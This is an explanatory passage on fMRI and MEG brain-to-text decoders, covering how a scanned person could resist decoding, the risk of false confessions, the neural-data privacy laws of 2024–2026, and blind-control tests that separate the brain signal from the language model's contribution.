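In 2023, the strongest protection for an unwilling person was the decoder's need for training. Huth told UT Austin that a person had to spend up to 15 hours in the scanner, "being perfectly still" and paying attention to stories, before the decoder worked well. An unwilling person could spoil the training on any day of scanning, so an interrogator would have had to keep them cooperative for weeks.

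Tang and Huth's converter removes most of this protection, though the decoder loses about half its margin over chance. An unwilling person would have to cooperate for an afternoon at most, and watching cartoons takes less effort than following hours of podcasts. The purpose of the scan is also easier to disguise, because someone told it is for a study of vision has little reason to object to watching a Pixar short.

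The new person still has to watch the films. If they shut their eyes or think hard about something else, their brain activity won't match that of the reference brains, and the converter will learn the wrong weights. An eye tracker would detect closed eyes but not inattention. The 2025 scores also come from willing participants who had spent many hours in the scanner and knew how to keep still.

Scans from a study that a person cooperated with could also, in principle, be decoded later without that person's cooperation. The people whose scans train the converter don't have to watch the film at the same time or for the same purpose. If a person once watched a film in a scanner for another study, a laboratory could show that film to its own reference participants and use the stored scans to train a converter. It could then try to decode anything else the person heard or imagined during the same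 recordings.

### A scanner that needs a still head

Even with the converter, a person must be scanned with fMRI, both while watching the films and during the later decoding. Nobody can be scanned this way without noticing, because an MRI machine fills a room and the person has to lie inside it.

Movement is the simplest way to ruin a scan. If the head shifts by the width of a voxel, activity from one patch of brain turns up in the neighbouring voxel. Software can correct an occasional shift but works poorly when movement is constant. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, an ethics paper that predates the decoder, points out that simple muscle movements can make an entire dataset unusable. It adds that researchers can usually detect this sabotage, because the person's data are much noisier than everyone else's. They have more trouble detecting people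 who lie still and let their minds wander, or who do the task only some of the time.

An interrogator can punish someone for moving, but may not be able to tell whether a motionless person is listening or silently naming animals.

Better hardware could weaken this protection. Huth expects the method to work with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses a portable cap of light sensors. The cap would make scanning an unwilling person much more practical, though the team's test with blurred fMRI data suggests that the decoder would be less accurate with it.

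### Whether people could keep resisting

A person's ability to resist the decoder doesn't depend on how it was trained, so people should still be able to resist when the converter is used. A decoder adapted in an hour also makes more errors than those in the 2023 tests, even when the person cooperates, and would probably be easier to confuse.

The 2023 tests don't measure how well resistance would hold up under long or repeated questioning. Naming animals during a short story is easy, but it is much harder to keep doing so for several hours, tired and frightened, while someone asks questions that matter a great deal. The interrogator can also ask the same question twenty times and average the scans. If the person thinks about a different animal each time but has the same reaction to the question, averaging partly cancels out the animals and leaves the reaction.

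Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, discusses Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong's argument that semantic decoders carry a greater risk of surveillance than speech implants because of where in the brain they get their signal. An implant over the motor cortex records attempts to speak, so a person who doesn't want to communicate can simply not try. A semantic decoder like the Texas one uses activity that occurs whether or not the person means to say anything.

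The argument is sound within its limits, but the Texas decoder seems to need thoughts that a person forms very deliberately. Meaning may always be active in the brain, but too weakly for fMRI to detect.

Blocking a decoder also doesn't keep everything in a scan private. Ienca distinguishes decoding a current thought from making statistical inferences about a person, such as their risk of depression or of a brain disease. Those inferences don't require knowing what the person is thinking, so thinking about animals to block the decoder may not prevent them.

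### When someone believes a wrong decoding

A decoder can harm an unwilling person even if it fails to read their mind. The Texas decoder produces fluent English no matter how poor the scan is, and someone who wants a confession may believe the output.

The researchers could check the decoded text against a transcript. An interrogator would have no transcript and so couldn't tell accurate passages from inaccurate ones. Errors like those in the published samples, such as reporting a scream that the speaker had only considered, would be serious in a police file.

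If an investigator asked an innocent person in the scanner, "Did you hide the gun in the garage?", the decoder could turn the question itself into a false confession. The decoder works best on heard speech, so if it works at all, it should produce something about a gun and a garage. Because it has trouble with pronouns, the text might well read "I hid the gun in the garage".

*Mind captioning*, a 2025 paper on generating descriptions of videos that people watched or imagined in a scanner, acknowledges a similar problem. Participants read prompts telling them which video to imagine, and because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, scans of the imagining period could have included activity from reading the prompt. The paper argues that this mattered less because its decoders were trained only on silent visual material. The Texas decoder lacks that protection because it was trained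 on speech.

Even a fairly accurate decoder would mislead an investigator looking for something rare. In another invented case, police scan 10,000 people, of whom 100 have hidden a weapon. The decoded text mentions a weapon for 80% of those 100 and for 10% of the other 9,900. That gives 80 correct texts and 990 false ones, so more than nine in ten of the incriminating texts come from innocent people.

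The choice of language model could make this worse. The Texas decoder tends to write autobiographical stories because of GPT-1's extra training, and a police version trained on confessions would likewise tend to write confessions.

fMRI lie detection is a precedent. Some studies reported accuracy as high as 90%, and companies sold private tests, but other studies found that people could learn to fool the scanner. Courts have historically kept the results out of evidence, but interrogators, employers and intelligence services don't need a judge's permission to rely on such scans.

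Ienca writes that "every decoder is a model-mediated hypothesis about meaning", and compares decoding to reading unfamiliar handwriting. Ienca doesn't think this makes decoding harmless, since reading someone's diary also involves interpretation and is still a violation. An unwilling person could therefore be wronged if the decoder gets a private thought right, or if it attributes to them a thought they never had. Privacy law is mostly designed to address the first of these wrongs.

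### Neural-data laws since 2024

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to extend privacy law to brain data, and California followed that year, according to *California Extends Data Privacy Protections to Brain Waves with SB 1223*. The California law adds neural data to the "sensitive personal information" covered by the state's consumer privacy act. People can limit how a business uses and discloses such information and opt out of its sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration*.

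Colorado's law seems to be narrower. The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), a weak source because an AI model wrote it, describes the law as covering neural data used for identification. If that is right, the law might not apply to a company that decoded people's thoughts but didn't use the data to identify them.

Neither law would be likely to cover the Texas scanner, even if it were in Colorado or California. Both amend consumer privacy acts, which mainly regulate businesses, whereas a university that scans volunteers is doing research. The volunteers' main protection is the ordinary rule that researchers must obtain informed consent. Montana and Connecticut have also passed neural-data laws, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) adds Vermont, but neither source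 lists Texas.

Three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. According to Inside Privacy, the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, study how existing law governs neural data and where new rules are needed. The White House science office would also issue guidance on how federal agencies use certain neurotechnology. The bill would not directly restrict the use of scanners, but the guidance is more relevant to interrogation than the FTC study because it would cover agencies that question suspects. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

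In 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted what Lost Coast Outpost calls the first global standards for neural data. The standards are a recommendation, which doesn't bind governments. They would affect how researchers use a scanner only if a country or university wrote them into its own rules.

The main new law of 2026 is California's AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September along with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. The law exempts some aircraft, space and defence work where a federal rule or contract makes the monitoring reasonably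 necessary. It also allows tools that "ensure safety", but it isn't clear whether this permits neural monitoring, such as a headband that detects when a truck driver is getting tired.

AB 1883 comes closest to covering research brain scans, though probably by accident. Its definition of an employer includes the University of California, where Huth now works. If a laboratory there scanned its own paid staff to train a decoder, much as the Texas team scanned its own members, it would be an employer using AI to collect employees' neural data. The law defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects employee data by means other than direct observation by a person, and it has no exception for research or consent. A court might well decide that a volunteer study isn't workplace surveillance, but a careful university lawyer would probably advise the laboratory to recruit people the university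 doesn't employ.

Other proposals in California failed. SB 44 would have required businesses to use brain-computer interface data only for the purpose they collected it for, and then delete it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44 (Umberg)* (2025). The bill died in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*. Newsom also vetoed a broad ban on selling sensitive data as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

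Several states were still considering bills in August 2026, including two in Illinois that differ in which devices they cover. HB 5179 covers devices that can replace, improve or otherwise modify the nervous system's response to its surroundings. That seems to exclude MRI scanners, which only record. SB 2994 includes devices that record, and it applies to any public or private organisation that collects or analyses the data, which could include a university.

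SB 2994 excludes "downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as breathing rate and pupil dilation. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which is arguably a downstream physical effect too. AB 1883 raises a similar question, because its definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Courts would probably treat an fMRI scan as a measurement of brain activity, since that is what it is used for, but the drafters seem to have been thinking of electrodes.

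### New rights or existing privacy law

Those who want new protections argue that current law has gaps. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which supported the California and Colorado laws, told Bloomberg Law that health privacy rules typically cover medical procedures such as implants, but not a headband that someone buys to improve their concentration. Genser thinks companies could already be misusing such data. *When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that clear rules would help the industry because people would trust its products more.

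The argument for relying on existing law is that much of it already applies to neural data. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include collecting and sharing neural data. The FTC's rule on health data breaches probably applies too. But Antonopoulos adds that the FTC can't directly regulate medical devices and has to judge unfairness case by case. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) says that neural data are in many cases benign when taken alone. That is true of much of what a wristband records, but less true of a scan that someone can turn into sentences. A recording that is benign now can also become revealing when decoders improve.

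Ienca's position is somewhere between the two. Ienca favours consent tied to a stated purpose for decoding thoughts, while data protection tools, such as limits on reusing data and a test of whether the inference is necessary, seem more suitable for statistical inferences. A single set of "neurorights" might blur this distinction. It fits the Texas case fairly well, since consent to being scanned while watching cartoons shouldn't cover language decoding years later.

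Most of this debate concerns companies and their customers, but UT Austin's list of questions raised the fear that a government would use the decoder on a prisoner. Consumer privacy law would give the prisoner little protection. The US Constitution forbids the government to force people to testify against themselves, but courts have allowed compulsory blood tests because they treat the results as physical evidence. A decoded scan is a physical measurement that produces words, and it is unsettled whether a court would treat it as physical evidence or as testimony. An authoritarian regime wouldn't need a court's permission to use the decoder.

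## Does the text come from the brain or from the language model?

The Texas decoder's text comes from both the brain and the language model. The scan brings the text closer to what the person heard, while GPT-1 supplies the grammar, much of the wording and some invented detail. Researchers test this by removing the brain data and measuring how much worse the output gets. Such tests have also shown that some decoders gained nothing from the brain data, including one that a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz built from the Texas recordings.

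Fluent text alone is weak evidence that the content came from the brain. Even without a scan, a language model trained on autobiographical stories will write about things like a long drive or a quarrel with a parent, which are common in real stories. A reader who knows the real story may notice the matches and overlook the rest.

### What a blind control tests

In a blind control, researchers rerun a decoder on the same test without real brain data. They can replace the scans with zeros or noise, or give the candidate texts random scores instead of scores based on the scan. Everything else stays the same, including the language model and any hints the system receives. If accuracy barely changes, the brain data weren't helping.

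Some kinds of random text are much easier for a decoder to beat than others. Suppose words drawn from a dictionary score 5 on some measure, the language model scores 18 without brain data, and the decoder scores 22. The decoder beats the dictionary words by 17 points, but 13 of those points come from the language model. Text written by the decoder's own language model is a fairer comparison, though it still doesn't account for any help the decoder gets during the test.

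This kind of help has misled research on EEG. Several groups tested their EEG decoders with teacher forcing, which means giving the system the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. After "once upon a", a language model will guess "time" whatever the electrodes record. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) compared real EEG with random noise, with and without teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues describe the results for EEG and noise as comparable, which makes it doubtful that those systems were decoding the brain. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several representative systems can't produce useful text without teacher forcing.

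The Texas decoder never receives the correct previous words. It starts from a pronoun and continues from its own text, including any mistakes. The team also ran a blind control in 2023. Yang and colleagues report that decoding fell to chance when the team replaced the scan-based scores with random ones. When the team instead reset the text that the decoder was continuing, accuracy dropped for a while and then recovered. GPT-1 alone could not have returned to the story, so the scan must have been guiding the text throughout.

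Scoring candidate texts at random is a better control for this decoder than giving it a blank scan. In the Texas data, zero is each voxel's average, so an all-zero scan would favour texts for which the encoding model predicts little change from that average. That is a meaningless reason to choose a text. Yang and colleagues warn of a similar problem with noise, which a system may fail on simply because it looks nothing like the training data.

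### The same scans with four language models

The Texas team released its recordings and code, so other groups can rerun the method and change one part at a time. Sato and Kobayashi changed the language model. The original decoder used a version of GPT-1 with extra training on Reddit comments and podcast stories. They compared this version with GPT-1 before the extra training, and with two much larger models, Llama 3 and OPT. GPT-1 has 120 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, while Llama 3 has 8 billion and OPT has 6.7 billion. As a control, each model also generated 300 texts without brain data.

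Over the whole test story, all four decoders scored significantly above their own controls in all three volunteers. The scans therefore contributed to the text no matter which language model the decoder used.

The larger models predicted brain activity more accurately, but the decoders that used them produced text less similar to the story. With the original GPT-1, the text was significantly more similar to the story than expected by chance at 94% of time points, as measured by BERTScore. With the other three models, the figure was only 28% to 44%. GPT-1's advantage came largely from its extra training. The text it generated without brain data scored higher on BERTScore than the text the other three decoders produced from real scans.

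Sato and Kobayashi give two likely reasons. The extra training included stories from the same podcasts as the test story, and the model's vocabulary was small, so it often used the same words as the storyteller. When they switched to a measure that compares the meaning of whole passages, all four decoders scored higher than GPT-1 did without brain data.

One passage shows how the scan and the language model both shape the text. The storyteller describes roads getting wider, with more cars and lots of stores. The decoder with the original GPT-1 produced text about a main road, houses and a gas station. With Llama 3, it produced text about driving to an old military surplus store that is now a gun shop. Driving and shops probably came from the scan, since two very different language models both produced them, while the guns presumably came from Llama 3.

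A decoder's total score therefore depends partly on how similar its language model's usual output is to the test material. Better evidence about the brain comes from how much the decoder outscores text the model generates on its own. The original decoder did well on this comparison in Shalev's rerun, where its text ranked in about the top 1%. Sato and Kobayashi suggest that a model with broader training may work better when nobody knows in advance what the person will be thinking about.

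### A decoder that did as well without the scans

Suvakovic and colleagues, the Santa Cruz group, built two decoders in 2026. The first was an improved version of the Texas method that used 15,000 voxels instead of 10,000 and GPT-2 to propose words. The scores below are averages over three test stories for volunteer 3.

| Setup | METEOR | BLEU-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 voxels, GPT-1 | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.808 |
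| 15,000 voxels, GPT-1 | 0.140 | 0.185 | 0.810 |
| 15,000 voxels, GPT-2 | 0.144 | 0.195 | 0.813 |
| Better of the two 15,000-voxel setups for each story | 0.149 | 0.200 | 0.814 |

The researchers' headline figures, 0.149 and 0.200, come from the last row, where they chose the setup for each story after seeing the scores, which nobody could do with a new scan. The best single setup improved METEOR by about 7%, not the reported 11%, and on one of the three stories GPT-2 lowered the score. The word error rate was above 100% on every story, which happens only when the decoded text is longer than the real text. The rerun may therefore have estimated the number of words less well than the original, whose error rate was 92% to 94%.

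Suvakovic and colleagues didn't run a blind control on this decoder, so it's unclear whether the gain from GPT-2 reflects better use of the scan or just better predictions of how stories continue.

The researchers tested this on their second decoder, fMRIFlamingo, which works in the opposite direction from the first. It feeds the scan into a small version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, and Llama writes the words. The researchers left Llama unchanged and trained new components to pass the brain signal into it. Because a language model can often predict the next word from the previous ones without using a noisy scan, they hid half of the text during training to make the system rely on the scan.

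In one test, fMRIFlamingo had to pick the next word from 100 candidates, given the brain scan and the preceding words. It was right 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Accuracy stayed at about 43% when the researchers set all the scans to zero, but fell to roughly zero when they removed the preceding words instead. All of the apparent decoding had therefore come from the text. The test may also have been small, since 15 correct answers out of 35 would give 42.86%.

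A language model can rule out most of 100 random words without any data from the listener's brain, because most make no sense after "she picked up the". When fMRIFlamingo had to produce a word for each two-second image instead of picking one from a list, it was right for 22 of the 214 images with speech. The words it produced most often were common ones such as "and", with or without a scan.

Suvakovic and colleagues found that results were slightly worse with real scans than with zeros. They conclude that the brain signal did reach Llama, but in a form too unreliable to help, probably because there was too little training data. The way they simplified the scans may also have contributed. To save memory, they randomly sorted the voxels into 2,000 groups and averaged each group, so a voxel that responds to talk about family might be averaged with one that responds to places. This blurs the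 spatial pattern, which holds most of the useful information in fMRI.

The blind control discredits fMRIFlamingo's score on the 100-word test and any claim that this version of it reads the brain. It doesn't discredit the Texas decoder, whose performance fell to chance without the scan. In the Texas method, GPT-1 proposes words and the scan helps decide which texts are kept, so the scan affects the output by design. In fMRIFlamingo, training determines how much the scan matters, and the preceding text was a much easier source of correct answers than the scan.

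The failure also doesn't show that Llama is unsuitable for decoding, since Sato and Kobayashi's Llama decoder scored higher than its own control. Another decoder, described in *MindAlign* (2026), passed a similar test in June 2026. It decodes inner speech from a brain scan and a picture. A language model can describe the picture without any brain data, so the researchers kept the picture and replaced the scan with random fMRI. The scores dropped for every participant.

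### Leaving the writing out of the test

Researchers can also avoid generating text altogether, which keeps a language model from inflating the score this way. In the 2025 study described earlier, Jalouzot and colleagues had a decoder find the right passage among about 2,000. A language model turned each passage into a list of numbers but wrote nothing, so it couldn't fill gaps with plausible guesses. They avoided text generation partly because the scores "would highly depend on the generative model at hand".

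The decoder succeeded if the right passage was among its top ten guesses. Jalouzot and colleagues give the chance level as 0.05%, which seems to be a mistake, because ten guesses among 2,000 passages would succeed 0.5% of the time. Their average of 27% for the three volunteers with the most data is still more than 50 times the corrected chance level. But BrainLLM, a rival text decoder whose brain-derived numbers they put through the same test, averaged 1.6%, which is about three times chance instead of thirty. BrainLLM wasn't trained for this task, but the result suggests that a good part of its performance as a text decoder comes from its language model.

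Pooling several people's recordings hadn't helped, and Jalouzot and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether everyone had heard the same stories. They think this is because brains vary too much for eight people to be enough, and that hundreds of participants or better ways of aligning brains might change the result.

More hours of scans from the same person had helped, and Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) collected still more for *Cephalonauts One*. They scanned three French speakers listening to a podcast of true stories for 30 hours each, nearly twice as long as the Texas volunteers. As the training data increased to about 27 hours per person, the share of passages ranked in the top ten rose from 4–6% to 22–27% and was still rising. The correct passage typically ranked between about 44th and 68th out of 2,000.

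Better retrieval shows that fMRI contains information about a story that current decoders haven't fully extracted, although it doesn't guarantee better text. More hours in the scanner would apparently add to that information, but a bigger language model wouldn't.

### PredFT and SemDecoder

*Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (Yin, Ye and Li, 2026) describes PredFT, a decoder based on the theory that a listener's brain constantly predicts upcoming words. Its main network turns the scan into text. A second network learns to predict words a little further ahead from activity in brain areas linked to prediction, and the main network uses what the second has learned. The researchers trained PredFT from scratch on the scans and stories, so it doesn't start with a language model's general knowledge of English.

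They compared it with the Texas method, BrainLLM, and Zhao and colleagues' MapGuide decoder on the three Texas volunteers. Each table cell gives the scores for volunteers 1, 2 and 3, based on 20-second windows.

| Decoder | BLEU-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Texas method | 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.808, 0.813, 0.815 |
| BrainLLM | 0.24, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.833, 0.834, 0.838 |
| MapGuide | 0.27, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.827, 0.828, 0.828 |
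| PredFT | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.829, 0.835, 0.821 |

The scores for the Texas method are close to those from 2023, so the original results seem to hold up. All three newer decoders beat it on both measures, but their ranking varies. PredFT has by far the highest BLEU-1, while BrainLLM has the highest BERTScore for two of the three volunteers.

PredFT scores higher on BLEU-1 partly because its text is shorter. For volunteer 1, about 50% of PredFT's words matched the real text, but they covered only 24% of the real words, so PredFT wrote roughly half as many words as the storyteller spoke. The Texas decoder's figures were 19% and 20%, so its text was about the right length. PredFT recovered slightly more of the real words, but this difference is far smaller than the difference in BLEU-1.

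Yin and colleagues tested which brain areas help. Scores fell when they gave the second network randomly chosen areas, so the choice of areas matters. But the main network still received the real scan, so this test isn't a blind control. Their main comparisons also don't include a run without brain data, even though a network that learns English only from podcast stories can still learn which words such stories use most.

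Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*. Their decoder, SemDecoder, predicts the meaning of each word directly from the scan, as a list of numbers. The multilingual language model BLOOM then proposes words, and a beam search scores the resulting texts by how close their numbers are to the prediction and keeps the closest. BLOOM's probabilities determine which words are available but don't count towards the score. For the control, the researchers ran the same search with random scores, 200 times for each test text.

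SemDecoder was tested on 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, six bilingual people who read stories in Chinese and English, and 12 people who listened to news in Mandarin. It beat both the random control and the Texas method in every group, on all four measures. The Texas method ran on the same training and test data, which makes this a fairer comparison than comparing new scores with those from 2023.

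SemDecoder also beat the random control when it was trained on scans of people who heard one language and tested on scans of people who heard another. It did so in all six combinations of languages. The control used the same language model, so the improvement must have come from the scans. Chinese and French sound very different, so this is good evidence that the scans contain information about meaning.

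SemDecoder wouldn't necessarily beat the Texas method on the Texas volunteers. The recordings of *The Little Prince* contain about 1.7 hours per person, according to Collas and colleagues, while the Texas method was designed for 16 hours per person. SemDecoder shares most of its network across people and was first trained on other scans, both of which help when each person's recording is short. It also reads the scan at set delays after each word begins, so it needs the time of each word. The random control has the same number of words, so it's a fair test of whether the scan helps. But nobody would have those times for a patient telling a story silently, which is why the Texas decoder estimates them from the scan.

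### Why the papers' scores can't be ranked

A table of every published decoder, sorted by score, would be misleading even if they all used the Texas recordings.

The choice of test story alone can more than triple the score. For volunteer 3, Jalouzot and colleagues ranked the right passage in their top ten 51% of the time on average for the ten easiest stories, and 15% for the ten hardest. The easy stories were mostly conversational accounts of personal experience, with short sentences and slang. The hard ones were more formal and reflective. One of Suvakovic and colleagues' three test stories is among the ten easiest, and it gave them their highest BLEU-1 score. The result also depends on how many times the volunteer hears the story, and Sato and Kobayashi averaged the data from five hearings.

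How much text researchers score at a time can matter even more. fMRIFlamingo's BERTScore was 0.888 when Suvakovic and colleagues scored it one image at a time, and 0.772 when they scored a whole story. The first figure is higher than any in the table above, even though the decoder gained nothing from the scan.

BERTScore also comes in several versions. Sato and Kobayashi used a different scoring model from the original study's. Suvakovic and colleagues kept the original's model but not its extra weight for rare words, and Yin, Ye and Li used a version that also penalizes decoded words with no counterpart in the real text. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes BrainLLM-style decoders with three sizes of Llama. Their BERTScores were between 0.81 and 0.83, and the paper concludes that the text reliably preserves the story's meaning. The scores can't show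 that without a control, because BERTScore is high for almost any English. BLEU-1 was 0.12 with the best of the three models and 0.07 with the smallest, while BERTScore hardly changed.

Some decoders score too high because their training data included the test text. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, examined decoders trained on many people who had heard the same stories. If researchers hold out some listeners for the test but no stories, all of the test text can also appear in the training data. The decoder can then reproduce a story it has memorised. A control with text from an ordinary language model would not reveal this, because that model hasn't memorised the story, but a blind control on the trained decoder should. The Texas tests avoid the problem because they use stories that were in neither the scanner training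 nor GPT-1's extra training.

Similar-looking tests from overlapping teams can differ as well. Collas and colleagues' decoder ranked the right passage in the top ten out of about 2,000 in 22–27% of cases, after about 27 hours of training per person. Jalouzot and colleagues had averaged 27% on the same measure with half as much training. The extra hours may still have helped, because the candidates in Collas and colleagues' French test all came from a single scanning session, so many shared a speaker and a topic and were harder to tell apart. The two studies also used different languages, scanner settings and decoders.

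Collas and colleagues published their recordings with fixed training and test sessions and the code for a basic decoder, so that other groups can compare methods on the same task. So far the benchmark tests only whether a decoder can find a passage, and they hope later versions will require it to write its own text.

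## How it compares with other ways of decoding language in 2026

By 2026, implants were by far the best method for people who need to communicate. Among methods that don't require surgery, magnetoencephalography (MEG) had overtaken fMRI at recovering exact words, but only in narrower tasks such as typing. fMRI still seemed to give the best results for decoding the meaning of what a person hears, watches or imagines.

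These gaps are hard to judge from published scores because the volunteers were doing different tasks. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports a word accuracy of 61% for its MEG decoder, compared with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% is almost certainly the Texas decoder, which had a word error rate of 92% to 94%. But Meta's volunteers were typing short sentences, while the Texas volunteers were listening to stories.

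### Typing

Meta's decoder, Brain2Qwerty, uses the magnetic fields outside a person's head to work out what they are typing. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records these fields, can take a thousand measurements a second, while the Texas team's fMRI scanner took one image every two seconds. A typist presses several keys in two seconds, so an fMRI image would blend the brain activity for those keystrokes together.

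The team tested the first version on 35 volunteers. It got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% wrong with EEG electrodes on the scalp, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. It also required the exact time of each key press, so it would be no use to someone who can't press keys.

The second version doesn't need those times. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine healthy people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. They heard each sentence, paused briefly, and typed it without seeing the text on a screen.

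*Text Without Typing* describes a decoder with three stages. First, an encoder turns the MEG signal into a string of characters. A second network uses the spaces in that string to group the encoder's internal numbers into words, and learns to match each group to the numbers that the language model Qwen3 uses for the same word. Finally, a version of Qwen3 with extra training on the brain data writes a sentence using both the characters and the word numbers. In an invented example, the encoder might produce "tje dog sst on the mat", and Qwen3 would correct the two misspelled words.

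The Decoder's article gives the average errors with and without a language model. The N-gram model in the second row is from version 1 and makes local corrections based on which letters tend to follow each other.

| Output | Character error | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder and N-gram model | 26% | 43% |
| Full version 2 | 31% | 39% |

Qwen3 gets more words right but more characters wrong, because it produces a fluent sentence even when the signal is too poor to support one. For the volunteer with the worst results, its output was "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the real sentence was "cars are not allowed on this road". Only "not" is correct, so the word error rate is 6/7, or 86%. The Texas decoder has the same weakness, but Brain2Qwerty depends less on its language model, since its encoder alone has a word error rate of 55%.

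Results varied a lot between people. The best volunteer's word error rate was 22%, with 28% of sentences perfect and 47% containing at most one wrong word. (Meta's announcement puts the last figure at "more than half".)

The encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to roughly 25% with all 90. Training on everyone together instead of one person at a time also lowered the median word error rate, from 66.5% to 47.8%. Jalouzot and colleagues had found no such benefit from pooling fMRI recordings of stories. One likely reason for the difference is that people make fairly similar movements to press the same key, while the fine layout of meaning in the brain varies from person to person.

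Most of the useful signal in Brain2Qwerty comes from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, so the decoder recovers spelling rather than meaning. A typing decoder can easily tell "sofa" from "couch" because the keystrokes are quite different, but the Texas decoder probably can't, because the words mean nearly the same thing. It may confuse "sofa" with "soda", which differ by one letter typed on neighboring keys, if it works from typing, but a decoder that works from meaning should rarely make that mistake. A typing decoder would also produce nothing useful from someone watching a silent film.

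An implant can do the same task far better. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) reports on two people who can't move their arms or legs, one with the nerve disease ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Each had electrodes in the motor cortex, and a computer turned their attempted finger movements into keystrokes. They used 30 different movements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts*. They typed at up to 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Calibrating the decoder took as few as 30 sentences, compared with ten hours of typing for Brain2Qwerty.

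The implant study also bears on whether Brain2Qwerty could help its intended users. Meta's volunteers moved their fingers, which people with severe paralysis can't do, and The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes that the task would have to be rebuilt around imagined movement. The two implant users show that attempted movements can be enough for decoding when the electrodes are inside the brain, but nobody has shown that those signals are strong enough to decode whole sentences from MEG.

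Meta calls version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder and The Next Web report that it doesn't yet work in real time. It also needs a room-sized scanner. The team hopes to use portable sensors that work at room temperature, and found that the system worked nearly as well with half the usual number of sensors.

### Hearing words one at a time

Heard speech is a closer match for the Texas experiments, but the MEG results for it are much less secure. The largest study is *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), in which d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues at Meta and French research institutes combined recordings of 723 people who read or listened to Dutch, English or French.

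For each word, their decoder takes three seconds of MEG or EEG, starting when the word begins. A neural network processes the recordings for all the words in a sentence together and predicts a list of numbers for each word. The decoder then looks for the words with the most similar numbers. At best, the right word was among the top ten of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Many wrong answers were related in meaning to the right word. For "night", the top five were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed".

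Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better when people read than when they listened. The advantage for reading came partly from how the words looked, since long words tended to be decoded as other long words even when their meanings were unrelated.

In September 2026, Jayalath and Parker Jones found in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that much of the decoder's accuracy didn't depend on the brain. Suppose one word starts at 0 seconds and the next at 0.2 seconds. The decoder receives the recording from 0 to 3 seconds for the first word and from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds for the second. The two segments contain mostly the same data, shifted by 0.2 seconds, so the network can work out that the first word was very short and therefore more likely to be "the" than "remarkable".

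As a test, researchers trained the decoder on one person's recordings to choose among 50 common words, then trained it again on artificial signals with the same overlap.

| What the decoder received | Correct words |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |

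Chance is 2%. The result held in 32 more people and in other datasets. A further clue comes from the 2025 study, in which processing the sentence together helped in seven of nine datasets. In the other two, every written word stayed on the screen for the same length of time, so the intervals carried no information.

The timing problem doesn't invalidate all of the 2025 study, because simpler models that handled each word separately also beat chance. But its best scores for natural speech are probably too high, and so are those of some later decoders built on the same design. These include the Oxford group's own earlier decoder, which Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones presented in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* as the first non-invasive result to clearly beat the standard baselines. Brain2Qwerty seems mostly unaffected, because a similar test with artificial signals suggested that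 timing explained little of version 1's performance, and version 2 isn't given the times.

Jayalath and Parker Jones then built a decoder that handles each word separately, averages its predictions over several recordings of the same word, and uses a language model to choose a likely sentence. They tested it on 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for help or water, with a vocabulary of 92 words. The word error rate was 65.6% with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five.

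This time the brain data clearly mattered. With five recordings, the error rate was 74.3% without the language model and 73.8% with the language model alone, so the brain data and the language model each made up for what the other lacked. The error rate rose to 88.3% when the researchers shuffled the brain predictions among the words.

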